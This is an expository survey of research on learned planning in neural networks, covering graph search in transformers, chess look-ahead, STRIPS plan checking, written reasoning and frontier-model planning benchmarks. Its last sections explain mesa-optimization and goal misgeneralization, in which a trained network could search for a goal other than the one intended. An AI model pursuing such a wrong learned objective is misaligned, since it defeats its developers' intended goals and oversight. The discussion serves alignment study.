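In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) tested whether training produces such a method. They gave small transformers a shuffled list of directed edges, a start node and a goal node, and had them name the next node on a path to the goal. They measured a problem's difficulty by its *lookahead*, the number of steps a network must search to tell the right branch from the wrong ones. If the path to the goal has ten edges but every wrong branch ends after two, the lookahead is two.

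In ordinary random graphs, the lookahead is usually one or two, and larger values are exponentially rarer. A network trained on such graphs did badly even at a lookahead of five, although its training data included examples of that length. The team therefore designed a balanced set of graphs in which every lookahead was equally common and simple rules of thumb didn't help. After training on 883 million of these examples, a network with only six layers was nearly perfect on all the test sets, which had up to 41 nodes per graph and lookaheads of up to 20.

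They then worked out how the trained networks found their answers. For each graph, they changed individual attention weights to see which ones mattered, and changed node labels and positions to see what information each of those weights depended on. In almost all of the 2,000 graphs they examined, they traced an unbroken series of merged sets from the input to the answer. They found no such series when they applied the same analysis to an untrained network. The trained networks may also use other methods on some graphs, since finding one mechanism doesn't rule out another.

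The learned version was less efficient than the one in the table because many merges combined smaller sets than the largest available in that layer. This didn't matter on the training graphs, since six layers are more than the ideal method needs for 20 steps. But it limited extrapolation. A network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 could handle lookaheads of 13 and 14, but not longer ones.

Larger graphs were also much harder to learn. For each graph size, the team trained 14 eight-layer networks from different random starting points. The share that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, networks with more parameters reached a mediocre solution sooner, but their size had no clear relation to how much training they needed to find the correct one. Saparov and colleagues leave open whether much larger models, or a different training procedure, would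 do better.

Theorists had already shown that the number of layers needed to determine graph connectivity grows only logarithmically with the size of the graph, and the learned method fits that result. But the researchers identified the method by examining trained networks, and used experiments to find how hard it was to learn on larger graphs.

### Training graphs that are too hard

Ye and colleagues trained standard two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes to predict, for every pair of nodes, whether a path connects them. The networks got almost every new random graph entirely right, but almost none of the graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes or two separate cliques (groups in which every node is connected to every other).

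Limited depth can't explain this failure, because two layers of the simplified transformer can cover 3² = 9 steps. The longest path in a chain of ten nodes has nine steps, and in a clique every other node is one step away.

The team's theory explains what the networks learned instead. If the simplified transformer treats all nodes alike, each layer's weights split into two parts. One part combines information only between nodes that share neighbours, and carries out the search over several layers. The other uses only the number of neighbours each node has, and tends to classify two nodes as connected if both have many. This works well on random graphs, where such nodes usually belong to the same large component, but it fails on two cliques, where every node has nine neighbours and half of the pairs are unconnected.

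Training strengthens either the search or the counting rule, depending on the graphs. Suppose a training graph contains two connected nodes 12 steps apart. A two-layer network can't search that far, so it can reduce its error on this pair only by relying more on neighbour counts. Pairs in separate components reduce that reliance, because the counting rule wrongly predicts that they are connected. If too many training graphs exceed the network's capacity, the network uses the counting rule even on graphs that it could have searched.

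The proofs assume that no weight is negative and that the network has no MLPs. They also include a matching upper limit, showing that any such network with L layers fails on some graph with a path of 3^L + 1 steps. In experiments that allowed negative weights, simplified transformers were more than 99% accurate up to 9 steps with two layers and 27 steps with three, and became unreliable beyond that. A standard transformer with two layers also had a limit of nine steps.

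As a remedy, the theory suggests removing every training graph with a path longer than the network can search. When the team did this, standard two-layer transformers learned to solve the two chains and improved on the two cliques. Training graphs can also be too easy. A one-layer network, which has a capacity of three steps, generalized best when its training graphs included three-step paths but no longer ones. A small share of graphs beyond the limit did little harm.

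The failure on chains and cliques was observed before the theory explained it, but the capacity limit and the remedy were predicted from the network's structure, and both predictions held. The theory fits less well with the finding that adding layers didn't repair the original networks, since three layers cover 27 steps, more than any path in a 20-node graph has. Ye and colleagues suggest that a deeper network also needs to train on graphs close to its own capacity limit, which small graphs can't reach.

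### Learning a single graph from its pairs

A language model also has to reason about connections that it learned in training but that aren't in its prompt. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, trained each transformer on one fixed graph. Each input was only two nodes, and the network had to predict whether a path leads from the first to the second. The researchers tested it on pairs they had left out of training.

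They predicted that transformers would do well on grids whose edges all point in increasing directions. In a two-dimensional grid, a path leads from one node to another exactly when neither coordinate decreases. A network that has learned the coordinates can therefore tell whether a path exists by comparing them, without searching. As predicted, the transformers were nearly perfect on two-dimensional grids, and larger models did better. Five-dimensional grids with 100 nodes were much harder.

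Separate chains were harder too. With ten chains, test accuracy was about 60% for graphs of 50 nodes and 80% for graphs of 100 nodes, but close to 100% for graphs of 200 nodes or more. Larger models didn't help, and at 100 nodes the test error rose with model size.

Two coordinates are enough to arrange separate chains simply, although Roy and Saparov explain the difference by saying that such chains have no simple low-dimensional arrangement. For example, a chain from A to B to C can be placed at (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6), and another from D to E to F at (4, 1), (5, 2) and (6, 3). Moving along either chain increases both coordinates, while moving between chains always decreases one of them. The same arrangement works for any number of chains. So a compact solution exists, and the difficulty must lie in finding it. The amount of data, which Roy and Saparov also mention, is a more likely reason.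 Short chains contain far fewer connected pairs to learn from than longer ones. This would also explain why larger graphs helped more than larger models.

### Discovering a plan and carrying it out

Saparov's balanced training included problems of every difficulty, so a network could learn to search a few steps and then extend the method. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested what happens when a network never sees the easy problems. It used star graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead outwards from a central node. The network has to name the first node on the way to a goal at the end of one branch. All the branches look alike from the centre, so the network can't do better than guessing unless it traces the whole path. The depth of a problem is the number of edges from the centre to the goal.

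Each network trained at a single depth and received only the correct first node as its label. These are the greatest depths at which models beat guessing:

| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 3 8B | fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B and GPT-4o | fine-tuned | 5 |
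| GPT-5.4 | examples in the prompt | 7 |

Scale helped much more with the number of branches than with depth. With ten branches, the small transformer failed even at depth three, while Qwen 2.5 7B was perfect. Giving the small transformer 16 or 32 layers instead of eight didn't get it to depth four, and neither did more attention heads or wider layers.

GPT-5.4 could plan seven steps ahead some of the time, but it was reliable only to about four. The researchers counted a depth as reached if the model did detectably better than chance for at least one number of branches. On their scale, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, GPT-5.4 scored at least 0.98 at depth four, between 0.70 and 0.92 at depth five, and between 0.36 and 0.76 at depth six. OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for this model, so the researchers gave it examples in the prompt instead, and they switched off its written reasoning.

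The fine-tuned models could carry out longer plans than they could discover. Models trained on depths of six, seven or eight never beat guessing, but those trained at depth five solved some problems at depths of up to eight. When they failed on longer branches, they often chose a later node on the correct branch instead of the first one. Such mistakes made up 95% of all errors for Qwen 2.5 7B, which suggests that the model was tracing back from the goal and ran out of steps before reaching the first node.

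The course of training helps explain why search is so hard to discover. Networks first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which amounts to guessing the branch. Then they either jumped to nearly perfect accuracy or began to memorize the training graphs. A network that can trace four of six steps still can't identify the right branch, so its score doesn't improve and training gets little signal from the partial progress. When training mixes depths, learning to search three steps immediately improves the score and makes four steps easier to learn.

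Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers taught the small transformer to write out its steps, then gradually removed those steps from the training data. It then solved depth-six problems perfectly without writing anything, though only with two branches. It could therefore represent a plan twice as deep as any it had discovered from final answers.

An eight-layer network that merges sets could in principle cover hundreds of steps, so counting layers would not have predicted a ceiling of three. The explanation came after the experiments, and the exact ceilings may depend on the set-up. GPT-4o, for example, received only 100 training examples per configuration because of the cost. At depth five it succeeded with two, three, five and ten branches but failed with four, which suggests that luck in training also affects the results.

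### Newer and larger language models

OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.4, including GPT-6 Astra. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model design, quotes the company's chief scientist as saying that its frontier models, including Astra, have a computational depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka thinks Astra probably loops some of its layers, as the news site The Information reported, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. Neither statement measures how far the model can plan. Doubling the depth would double the reach of a model that traces one edge per layer, and square the reach of one that merges sets. But even quadrupling a transformer's layers may change nothing if training doesn't discover how to use them, as the star graphs showed.

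*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates what a model's structure allows instead of testing what the model has learned. It defines a model's *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest computation the model can do without readable intermediate steps. The paper gives upper bounds on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models and comes with a program that calculates them for other networks. A model cannot carry out a plan in one forward pass if the plan needs a longer serial computation than the bound, and it may not have learned to carry out shorter plans either.

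Ordinary text offers a looser test than star graphs. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts a model as planning only if its representation of a future word or concept causes it to produce both that word or concept and the earlier text that prepares for it. Some language models meet this standard in simple cases. They represent the word "accountant" early enough to write "an" before it instead of "a", and removing the representation changes the output. When completing rhyming couplets, models often choose a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

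### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network without the search. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token and chooses a move in one forward pass. It learned by imitating the results of an earlier version's search. Even without search, it plays at a rating of more than 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

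The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should influence its decision to play the knight move. (Studies of this network count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third.)

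To test this, they altered each puzzle slightly so that the original solution no longer worked. They then copied the network's activations for one square in one layer from the altered puzzle into its run on the original. Copying the square where the third move lands had an unusually large effect. In layer ten, the average reduction would lower a 50% probability of the correct first move to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, the most important other square had an effect less than a third as large on the scale they used.

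One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting this single connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention values, lowered the probability of the correct move from, for example, 50% to 18%. Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. When the third move was a rook move, cutting the connections out of its destination in the "rook heads" blocked information about that move's consequences. Such interventions had a similarly large effect in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions. A simple probe predicted the third move's destination from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network.

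The evidence applies to hard puzzles with one clear solution. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent replies by capturing a sacrificed piece on the square where the first move landed. The evidence was weaker when the reply landed on a different square. The study also followed only one line of play, so it didn't show that the network compares several lines, as a search would.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Information about both influenced the network's choice, but it was much harder to decode for more distant moves, and the seventh move seems to be close to the limit. The head in layer 12 responded to similar patterns of captures and replies whether they occurred early or late. So the network reuses part of its mechanism across future moves, but it can't look further ahead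 by running for longer, as a looped network might.

Cruz also found 609 positions with two lines of play that were about equally good. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other. This is evidence that the network considers alternatives, though Cruz can't rule out sophisticated pattern matching. A network could in theory learn how certain arrangements of pieces usually turn out without working through the moves.

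Part of this mechanism was predictable from the architecture. The network scores each possible move using only the squares where it starts and ends, so Jenner and colleagues guessed before their tests that it would store future moves on those squares. The guess was right for the destination squares, but the starting squares mattered little. They found the specialized heads by examining the network, and nobody derived the limit of about seven moves from its 15 layers.

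### Unusual boards and other rules

The Leela studies used positions from ordinary chess. *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) tested a transformer on boards unlike any in its training data. The network had 270 million parameters and learned from more than 500 million positions, each labelled with the best move according to Stockfish, a leading engine that searches explicitly. The training data excluded all positions that can arise only when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece, such as boards with three white queens. The network wasn't given the rules, and nothing prevented it from choosing an illegal move.

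| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards with up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network almost always played legal moves, but the quality of those moves varied much more. Agreement with Stockfish is hard to compare between rows because a puzzle usually has one good move, while an opening position has many. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, the network's choice was among Stockfish's top five in 66% of starting positions, but those positions have at most 20 or so legal moves.

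Whole games are a better test of planning. In ordinary chess, the network finished third in a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, ahead of levels 0, 1 and 2. In Chess960, it ranked above only level 0. It came last in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black has to capture every pawn. It still won 76 of its 500 Horde games, including 45 as Black, the side whose goal differs from ordinary chess.

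On Lichess, against people and other programs, the model earned almost the same rating in ordinary chess (1550) as in Chess960 (1571). The researchers suggest that human players also depend on familiar patterns and memorized openings, so the shuffled pieces handicap both sides. Stockfish searches in the same way from any starting position, so games against it better show how much the shuffling weakens the model.

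Mészáros and colleagues didn't examine the network's activations, so it is unknown whether it looked less far ahead on unfamiliar boards or looked equally far and misjudged the results. They also didn't predict from the architecture that rules would carry over better than strategy. A possible explanation after the fact is that rules require less search. Most rules concern how a single piece moves, which the network can check in a fixed number of steps on any board. But a piece may not move if this would expose its own king to attack, and checking this requires considering the opponent's possible replies. On the puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces, all of the network's few illegal moves broke this rule.

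## Planning by writing out intermediate steps

A language model makes one forward pass for every token it writes, and each pass takes all the text so far as input. *Written reasoning*, also called chain of thought, therefore lets a transformer compute in a loop. Each pass can add one small step, and the number of passes can grow with the problem, so the computation isn't limited to the layers of a single pass.

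Unlike a looped network, a language model carries tokens from one pass to the next. Choosing a token removes small errors, much as rounding does in graph networks with discrete states. But a language model only adds to its text and can't overwrite it the way a looped network can overwrite its state.

Suppose a model writes out the rounds of Bellman–Ford for the four-node graph. To compute the distance to c in round three, it needs the latest distance to a, and the text already contains three values for a: ∞, 4 and 3. On a chain of 100 nodes, the text would eventually contain about 100 values for each node. The update step is as easy as before, but the model has to find the right inputs in an ever longer text.

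### Facts, actions and effects

Much of the research on planning in text uses *STRIPS*, a notation from 1971. A state is the set of facts that are currently true. Each action has *preconditions*, which must hold before the action, and *effects*, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when it is taken and the goal holds at the end.

Take three blocks and a robot hand that can hold one block. Block C is on A, while A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B. This plan reaches it in four actions:

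| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take C off A | C on A, C clear, hand empty | holding C, A clear | C on A, C clear, hand empty |
| Put C down | holding C | C on table, C clear, hand empty | holding C |
| Pick up A | A on table, A clear, hand empty | holding A | A on table, A clear, hand empty |
| Stack A on B | holding A, B clear | A on B, A clear, hand empty | holding A, B clear |

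"Clear" means that nothing is on top of the block and the hand isn't holding it. Without the second action the plan would be invalid, because the hand would still be holding C when it tried to pick up A.

### Checking long plans

*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* examines whether a transformer that learned to check short plans can also check longer ones in a single pass. C-RASP, the language of counting and comparison, can't fully describe this task because it assumes a fixed set of symbols, and longer plans often involve new objects. The paper therefore defines C\*-RASP, which allows any number of object names and adds a *match* operation that compares the tokens around two positions. A program can use a match to establish that "pick up A" and "A is clear" refer to the same block, without containing anything specific to A. The guarantee for C-RASP programs extends to any task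 that has a C\*-RASP program, even if the longer plans contain more objects.

Whether a program exists depends on how actions change facts:

- In *delete-free* problems, actions never make a fact false. A fact is true if it was true at the start or if at least one action has made it true, so counting is enough.
- In *well-formed* problems, every effect really changes its fact. In the example, A starts out covered. The first action makes it clear, the third makes it not clear and the fourth makes it clear again. That is two changes to "clear" and one away from it, so A is clear at the end.
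- In general STRIPS problems, an action may make a fact true that is already true. Suppose we add red balls to a bag twice and then remove all red balls. The count is two additions and one removal, yet the bag contains no red balls. A checker has to find the last relevant action, as in the door problem, which has no C-RASP program.
- With *conditional effects*, the result of an action depends on the current state. In the puzzle Lights Out, pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off. Whether a light is on then depends on whether the number of presses is odd or even, which is parity.

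The results for the last two classes are that some problems in them have no program, not that every problem is out of reach.

Small transformers trained on plans of 11 to 100 actions remained highly accurate on plans of 101 to 200 in the well-formed and delete-free versions of the planning domains, even when the longer plans involved more objects. Accuracy fell in the domain with redundant additions and removals. On 5×5 Lights Out, the transformer did no better than chance.

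The transformer generalized perfectly when the researchers rewrote the same puzzle in a well-formed way. They replaced each press with a separate action for every on/off combination of the pressed light and its neighbours. A corner light has two neighbours, so pressing it becomes 2³ = 8 actions, and the whole grid needs 512 actions instead of 25. But each action specifies which of these lights are on, so whoever writes the plan has to keep track of them, and the network only checks the result.

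The favourable case is common. For 70% of the domains in the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, the standard problem generators produce only well-formed problems. However, these results are about checking a finished plan, and finding one can be much harder.

### Writing steps that the model can find again

In principle, a transformer that writes out its reasoning can carry out any computation. Earlier proofs constructed weights that let it simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a general-purpose computer, by writing down the machine's steps. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* examines whether a transformer can learn to do this from short examples and still be correct on longer ones.

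Writing out intermediate steps greatly extends what a transformer can represent. But with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, theory predicts no such extension for methods that a transformer can learn from short examples and apply at every length. If C-RASP can describe the written steps, the problem already belongs to TC⁰, a class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve. Transformers without written reasoning are also limited to this class.

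Written reasoning can still help within the class, for example with parity. A C-RASP program can alternate between writing "even" and "odd", starting with "even", until it has written one more word than the number of ones in the input. For the input 1101 it writes four words, and the last word, "odd", is the answer. This requires only counting and looking at the previous word. Transformers that learned this format on inputs of up to 30 symbols remained accurate at twice that length, while a more conventional format failed.

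Two operations make more general reasoning difficult: copying text with repeated symbols and finding the latest of several values. For copying, the paper proposes *signpost tokens*, which give every memory location a unique label so the model can look it up by label instead of position. For finding the latest value, it proposes *value-change logging*, which records a value only when it changes and writes both the old value and the new one. In the Bellman–Ford example, the history of node a would read "∞ to 4" and then "4 to 3". The value 4 appears once as a new value and once as an old one, so it is out of date, while 3 appears only as a new value and must be current. The model can therefore identify the current value by counting, as it does in well-formed plans, instead of searching for the latest entry.

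The paper proves that an idealized learner with unlimited signposts and this way of logging can simulate any Turing machine at every length. The text grows roughly in proportion to the machine's running time. In experiments with ordinary training, signposts let models track the order of five objects on problems up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding value changes extended the range further. The paper reports only the three best training runs for each format, selected partly by their performance on longer problems, so these results show what training can achieve but not how often it does.

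The format also matters for pretrained language models. In tests of three open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, signposts in the prompt's worked examples generally improved accuracy on longer problems. All three models were also better at naming a variable's final value after many lines of code when comments recorded each old and new value.

### Building more of the planner in

Other researchers build part of the algorithm into the network or into the program around it. Gupta, Pallagani and colleagues (2026), in *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models*, trained models to predict the next state instead of the next action. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, changed attention so that it finds the latest relevant action. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, showed the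 network only the instruction it needs at each step. High scores in these studies mean different things, because the test problems were new in different ways:

| Design and task | Training | Test | Success | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state, Blocksworld | 4–7 blocks | 9–17 blocks | 50% | larger problems |
| Latest action, Blocksworld | up to 50 actions, 8 blocks | up to 200 actions, 8 blocks | 99.8% | longer sequences, same blocks |
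| One instruction, Blocksworld and pancake sorting | 5–40 objects | 5–40 objects | over 99% | different problems, same sizes |
| One instruction, Tower of Hanoi | some instructions for 1–15 disks | 1–15 disks | 92% | unseen instructions, same sizes |

Only the study in the first row tests problems with more objects than those in training. Its planner uses exact code to list every state that a valid action could lead to, then moves to the one closest to the model's prediction. The planner therefore never takes an invalid action, but it may keep moving without reaching the goal. The best version solved all the new Blocksworld problems of about the training size and half of the larger ones. On the larger problems, a transformer trained to treat object names as interchangeable solved 13%, and two earlier transformer planners solved none.

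Predicting states was not enough. The successful versions described each state by counting local patterns in a graph of its objects and facts. This description works for any number of objects and is as informative as the messages in a standard graph network. When Gupta and colleagues instead gave the models a fixed slot for each object, the models solved none of the larger Blocksworld problems. The best Blocksworld model was also a collection of decision trees, and a recurrent neural network with the same inputs solved only 15% of the problems.

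Results in other domains were mixed. On larger problems where an agent has to visit every square of a grid, the best version solved 100%, compared with 64% for the transformer. On those where a robot has to carry balls between rooms, the best version solved 42% and the transformer solved 79%. None of the learned planners solved any of the larger problems that involve delivering packages by truck and plane, though one of the new models had solved 85% of such problems at about the training size.

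Núñez-Molina and colleagues used *stick-breaking attention*, which works backwards through the earlier tokens. Each token receives a score S between 0 and 1, takes that share of the attention still available, and leaves the rest for the tokens before it. The weight that position i gives to an earlier position j is therefore

w(i, j) = S(i, j) × (1 − S(i, j + 1)) × … × (1 − S(i, i − 1))

If two earlier actions both have a score of 1, the later one gets all the weight. This is the operation that C-RASP lacks.

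The networks had to label each action in a sequence as possible or not, and a sequence counted as correct only if every label was right. Transformers with standard attention and two common kinds of position encoding got 23.7% and 36.3% of the test sequences right. About a quarter of these sequences were no longer than those in training, so the network that scored 23.7% must have failed on nearly everything longer. Although Blocksworld is well-formed, the theory of plan checking doesn't guarantee better results here, because its guarantee assumes learned position encodings or none.

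The study also tried the *STRIPS Transformer*, a much more structured design that matches the algorithm more closely. It has an attention head for each fact. For each action, three numbers encode whether that fact is a precondition, whether the action changes it and whether the action makes it false. With the right numbers, the network is exactly correct on sequences of any length, and researchers can read the rules of the domain from its weights. But it was harder to train by gradient descent than the more ordinary transformer with stick-breaking attention, and it needed more data. In some runs it didn't even fit the training data well.

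Futuhi and Sturtevant keep the plan in an external memory. At each step, the network reads one instruction, writes any actions and new instructions that follow from it, and outputs the memory location to read next. In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks has to move from one peg to another without a larger disk resting on a smaller one. The instruction to move n disks expands into three: move the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, move the largest disk, and move the smaller disks back on top of it. With 15 disks the plan has 32,767 moves, but the network never has to read more than a short instruction in a single step.

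Most of the failures on this puzzle came from arithmetic with numbers the network hadn't seen. A version that always takes the top instruction from a stack needs no memory addresses, and it handled up to 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. In both versions, the training examples show the network how to expand each instruction, so it learns to execute a known algorithm rather than discover one.

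The paper also derives a bound on errors. Let ε be the chance of an error in one step and c the greatest chance of recovering from an earlier error. The long-run chance of a wrong result is then at least

1 − c / (c + ε)

With invented values of 0.1% for ε and 1% for c, the bound is about 9%. In the paper's model, irrelevant text pushes ε up towards the error rate of random guessing, which raises the bound to about 99%. Some language models write correct plans after tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning, so language models seem to ignore irrelevant text much better in practice than in the paper's model.

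### Frontier models on harder and larger problems

The best current models plan far better than those of a year ago, but they still succeed much less often on harder problems. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on five games in which the model sees a picture of the board and chooses one action at a time. In one game, it rotates pieces of pipe until they all connect to a source. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 81.87% of the easy episodes and 17.73% of the hard ones, or 49.80% overall. The older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.80% overall, and people solved 99.87% of the easy episodes.

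The easy and hard levels differ in several settings, so the drop between them doesn't measure the effect of size alone. Planning also isn't the cause of every failure. Ge and colleagues examined the mistakes two other models made in the pipe game and found that 90% came from misreading the picture.

Two benchmarks from October 2026 also leave the effect of size unclear. In *Embodied Playground* (2026), which contains robotics tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on its first attempt 18.42% of the time in the easy set and 8.81% in the hard set. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 48.1% of 77 long computer tasks, but it could run programs in that benchmark.

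The clearest evidence on size comes from an older model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, gave it Blocksworld problems as shuffled lists of facts. In one series, it had to collect between 4 and 220 goal blocks, each buried in its own tower, and stack them in a given order. The shortest plan has this many steps:

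2 × (number of blocks on top of goal blocks) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1)

In the three-block example, one block is on top of A and there are two goal blocks, so the plan has four steps. With 100 goal blocks and three other blocks on top of each, the shortest plan has 798 steps.

The model solved some problems with more than 100 goal blocks, while LAMA, a widely used classical planner, had difficulty at about 25. But the model solved only about 58% of the series. The paper describes all of the model's successful plans as optimal, which is hard to reconcile with its report that only 21% of the problems in this series received an optimal plan.

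The model used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the plan, whatever the size of the problem, and its failures clustered at the highest token counts. This suggests that the model repeated the same short piece of reasoning for each step and failed when it ran out of room for more tokens.

These problems require little search, because the model can clear each tower separately. When each tower contained two goal blocks, the success rate stayed the same, but the model found an optimal plan for only 10% of problems, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues also disguised the problems as abstract graph puzzles. On these, the model began to fail at about 90 goal blocks and failed consistently above 150.

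A broader comparison supports the same conclusion. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested models without tools on 360 new problems from eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, and the best of three classical planners solved 234. GPT-3.5 had solved none. When random strings replaced all the meaningful names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. It was limited to 65,536 reasoning tokens, enough for a plan of about 1,400 steps at 47 tokens per step.

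Corrêa and colleagues don't report success by size, but success varied by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in a domain where the same pattern of actions repeats. It solved 15 of 45 in Sokoban, where one wrong push can make a level unsolvable, compared with 22 for the best classical planner.

Written reasoning may help with some parts of planning much more than others. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked open models with up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions about planning problems. Larger models and written reasoning improved answers to local questions, such as which actions are possible now and what state an action leads to, but hardly improved answers to questions about the whole space of states, such as whether a fact can ever become true or whether every plan must make it true at some point. Written steps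 suit local questions because the model can work out the effect of one action in each step. The gap may be smaller for frontier models, which the study didn't include.

### Leaving the search to a program

Instead of searching in text, a model that can run code can translate the problem into a formal description and pass it to a classical planner, or write its own search program. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested the first approach on PlanBench, a set of planning problems for language models. With a planner, GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of the four domains and more than 90% in the fourth, but it did much worse alone. The planner made almost no difference for Gemini 3 Flash, which averaged 97%.

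A high score of this kind isn't evidence that the network itself extrapolates, because a correct Bellman–Ford program works on graphs of any size and the model only has to write it once. The model can still make mistakes when translating a problem for a planner. If it leaves out a precondition, for example, even a correct planner may return a plan that doesn't work in the real problem.

Núñez-Molina and colleagues separated learning the rules from applying them. They asked their trained transformers which facts were true after each action, inferred every action's preconditions and effects from the answers, and gave these rules to a classical planner. When the rules came from answers on short sequences, the planner solved every test problem with eight blocks, even for the two standard transformers that had failed on longer sequences. It solved none when the rules came from those two transformers'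 answers on long sequences. The two networks had learned enough about each action for an exact planner to use, but they couldn't keep track of the blocks over 200 actions on their own.

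## Whether the goal carries over along with the planning

Bellman–Ford does almost all its computation without using a destination. In the four-node graph, three rounds give the distances from s to every node. The planner needs the destination only afterwards, to trace a route back from it. The route is s, b, a, c if the destination is c, and s, b, a if the destination is a. The update step is the same in both cases, so a network that has learned it perfectly still needs something else to pick the destination.

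Value iteration takes the goal as input, in the form of a reward map, and its update step works for any such map. Suppose the reward was in the top right corner of every maze used to train a value iteration network. The subnetwork that turns pictures into reward maps could learn to mark either the reward or the corner, and both would produce the same maps, routes and loss during training. A close match between architecture and algorithm reduces the number of examples the network needs to learn the update step, but no number of these mazes would distinguish the two goals.

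### Optimizers that training produces

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how a trained network could end up searching for ways to achieve the wrong goal. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it does no searching.

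Training is an optimizer, since it searches for weights that score well on a *base objective*, such as reward. If the resulting network is also an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call it a *mesa-optimizer* and its objective the *mesa-objective*. Programmers directly choose only the base objective. In the paper's example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors, and every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" score equally well. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might go to the doors, go to the red objects, or fail to do anything sensible.

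To explain when training would produce a mesa-optimizer, they use a toy model. An environment has N different versions, each of which requires its own behaviour. Training can supply P bits of optimization in total, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. It spends f(x) bits on building a search procedure that contributes x bits whenever the network runs, and divides the rest among the N versions. Each version then receives

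(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. Suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of search costs ten bits to build (invented figures). With five versions, the formula gives 200 − x, so building any search is a waste. With 100 versions it gives 10 + 0.9x, so training should build as much search as it can. Varied training problems therefore favour learned search.

Hubinger and colleagues also expect architecture to affect how likely mesa-optimizers are. Memory that carries over between steps and a bias towards simple solutions, which can come from sharing weights, should make them more likely. A penalty on computing time should make them less likely. Building a search procedure into the network may reduce the benefit of learning another one, but the network can still supply the objective for the built-in search, as value iteration networks do. Training must also be able to reach an optimizer through gradual improvements.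 This can fail on star graphs, where a network that could trace four of six steps scored no better than one that guessed.

Networks that fit iterative planning algorithms well also have shared weights and memory, so if the argument is right, a good fit makes learned search more likely. But this part of the argument is theoretical, and it covers only whether a network learns to search, not what it will search for. The closest example so far is the Sokoban network that grows and prunes plans, although it seems to choose between routes mostly by which one connects first.

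### Wrong goals without internal search

A system can pursue a goal without searching for ways to achieve it. Hubinger and colleagues note that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) avoids this question by defining goals through behaviour. A model is capable of a task if a little extra tuning makes it do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Under these definitions, goal misgeneralization also requires the model to be capable of the intended task in the new situation.

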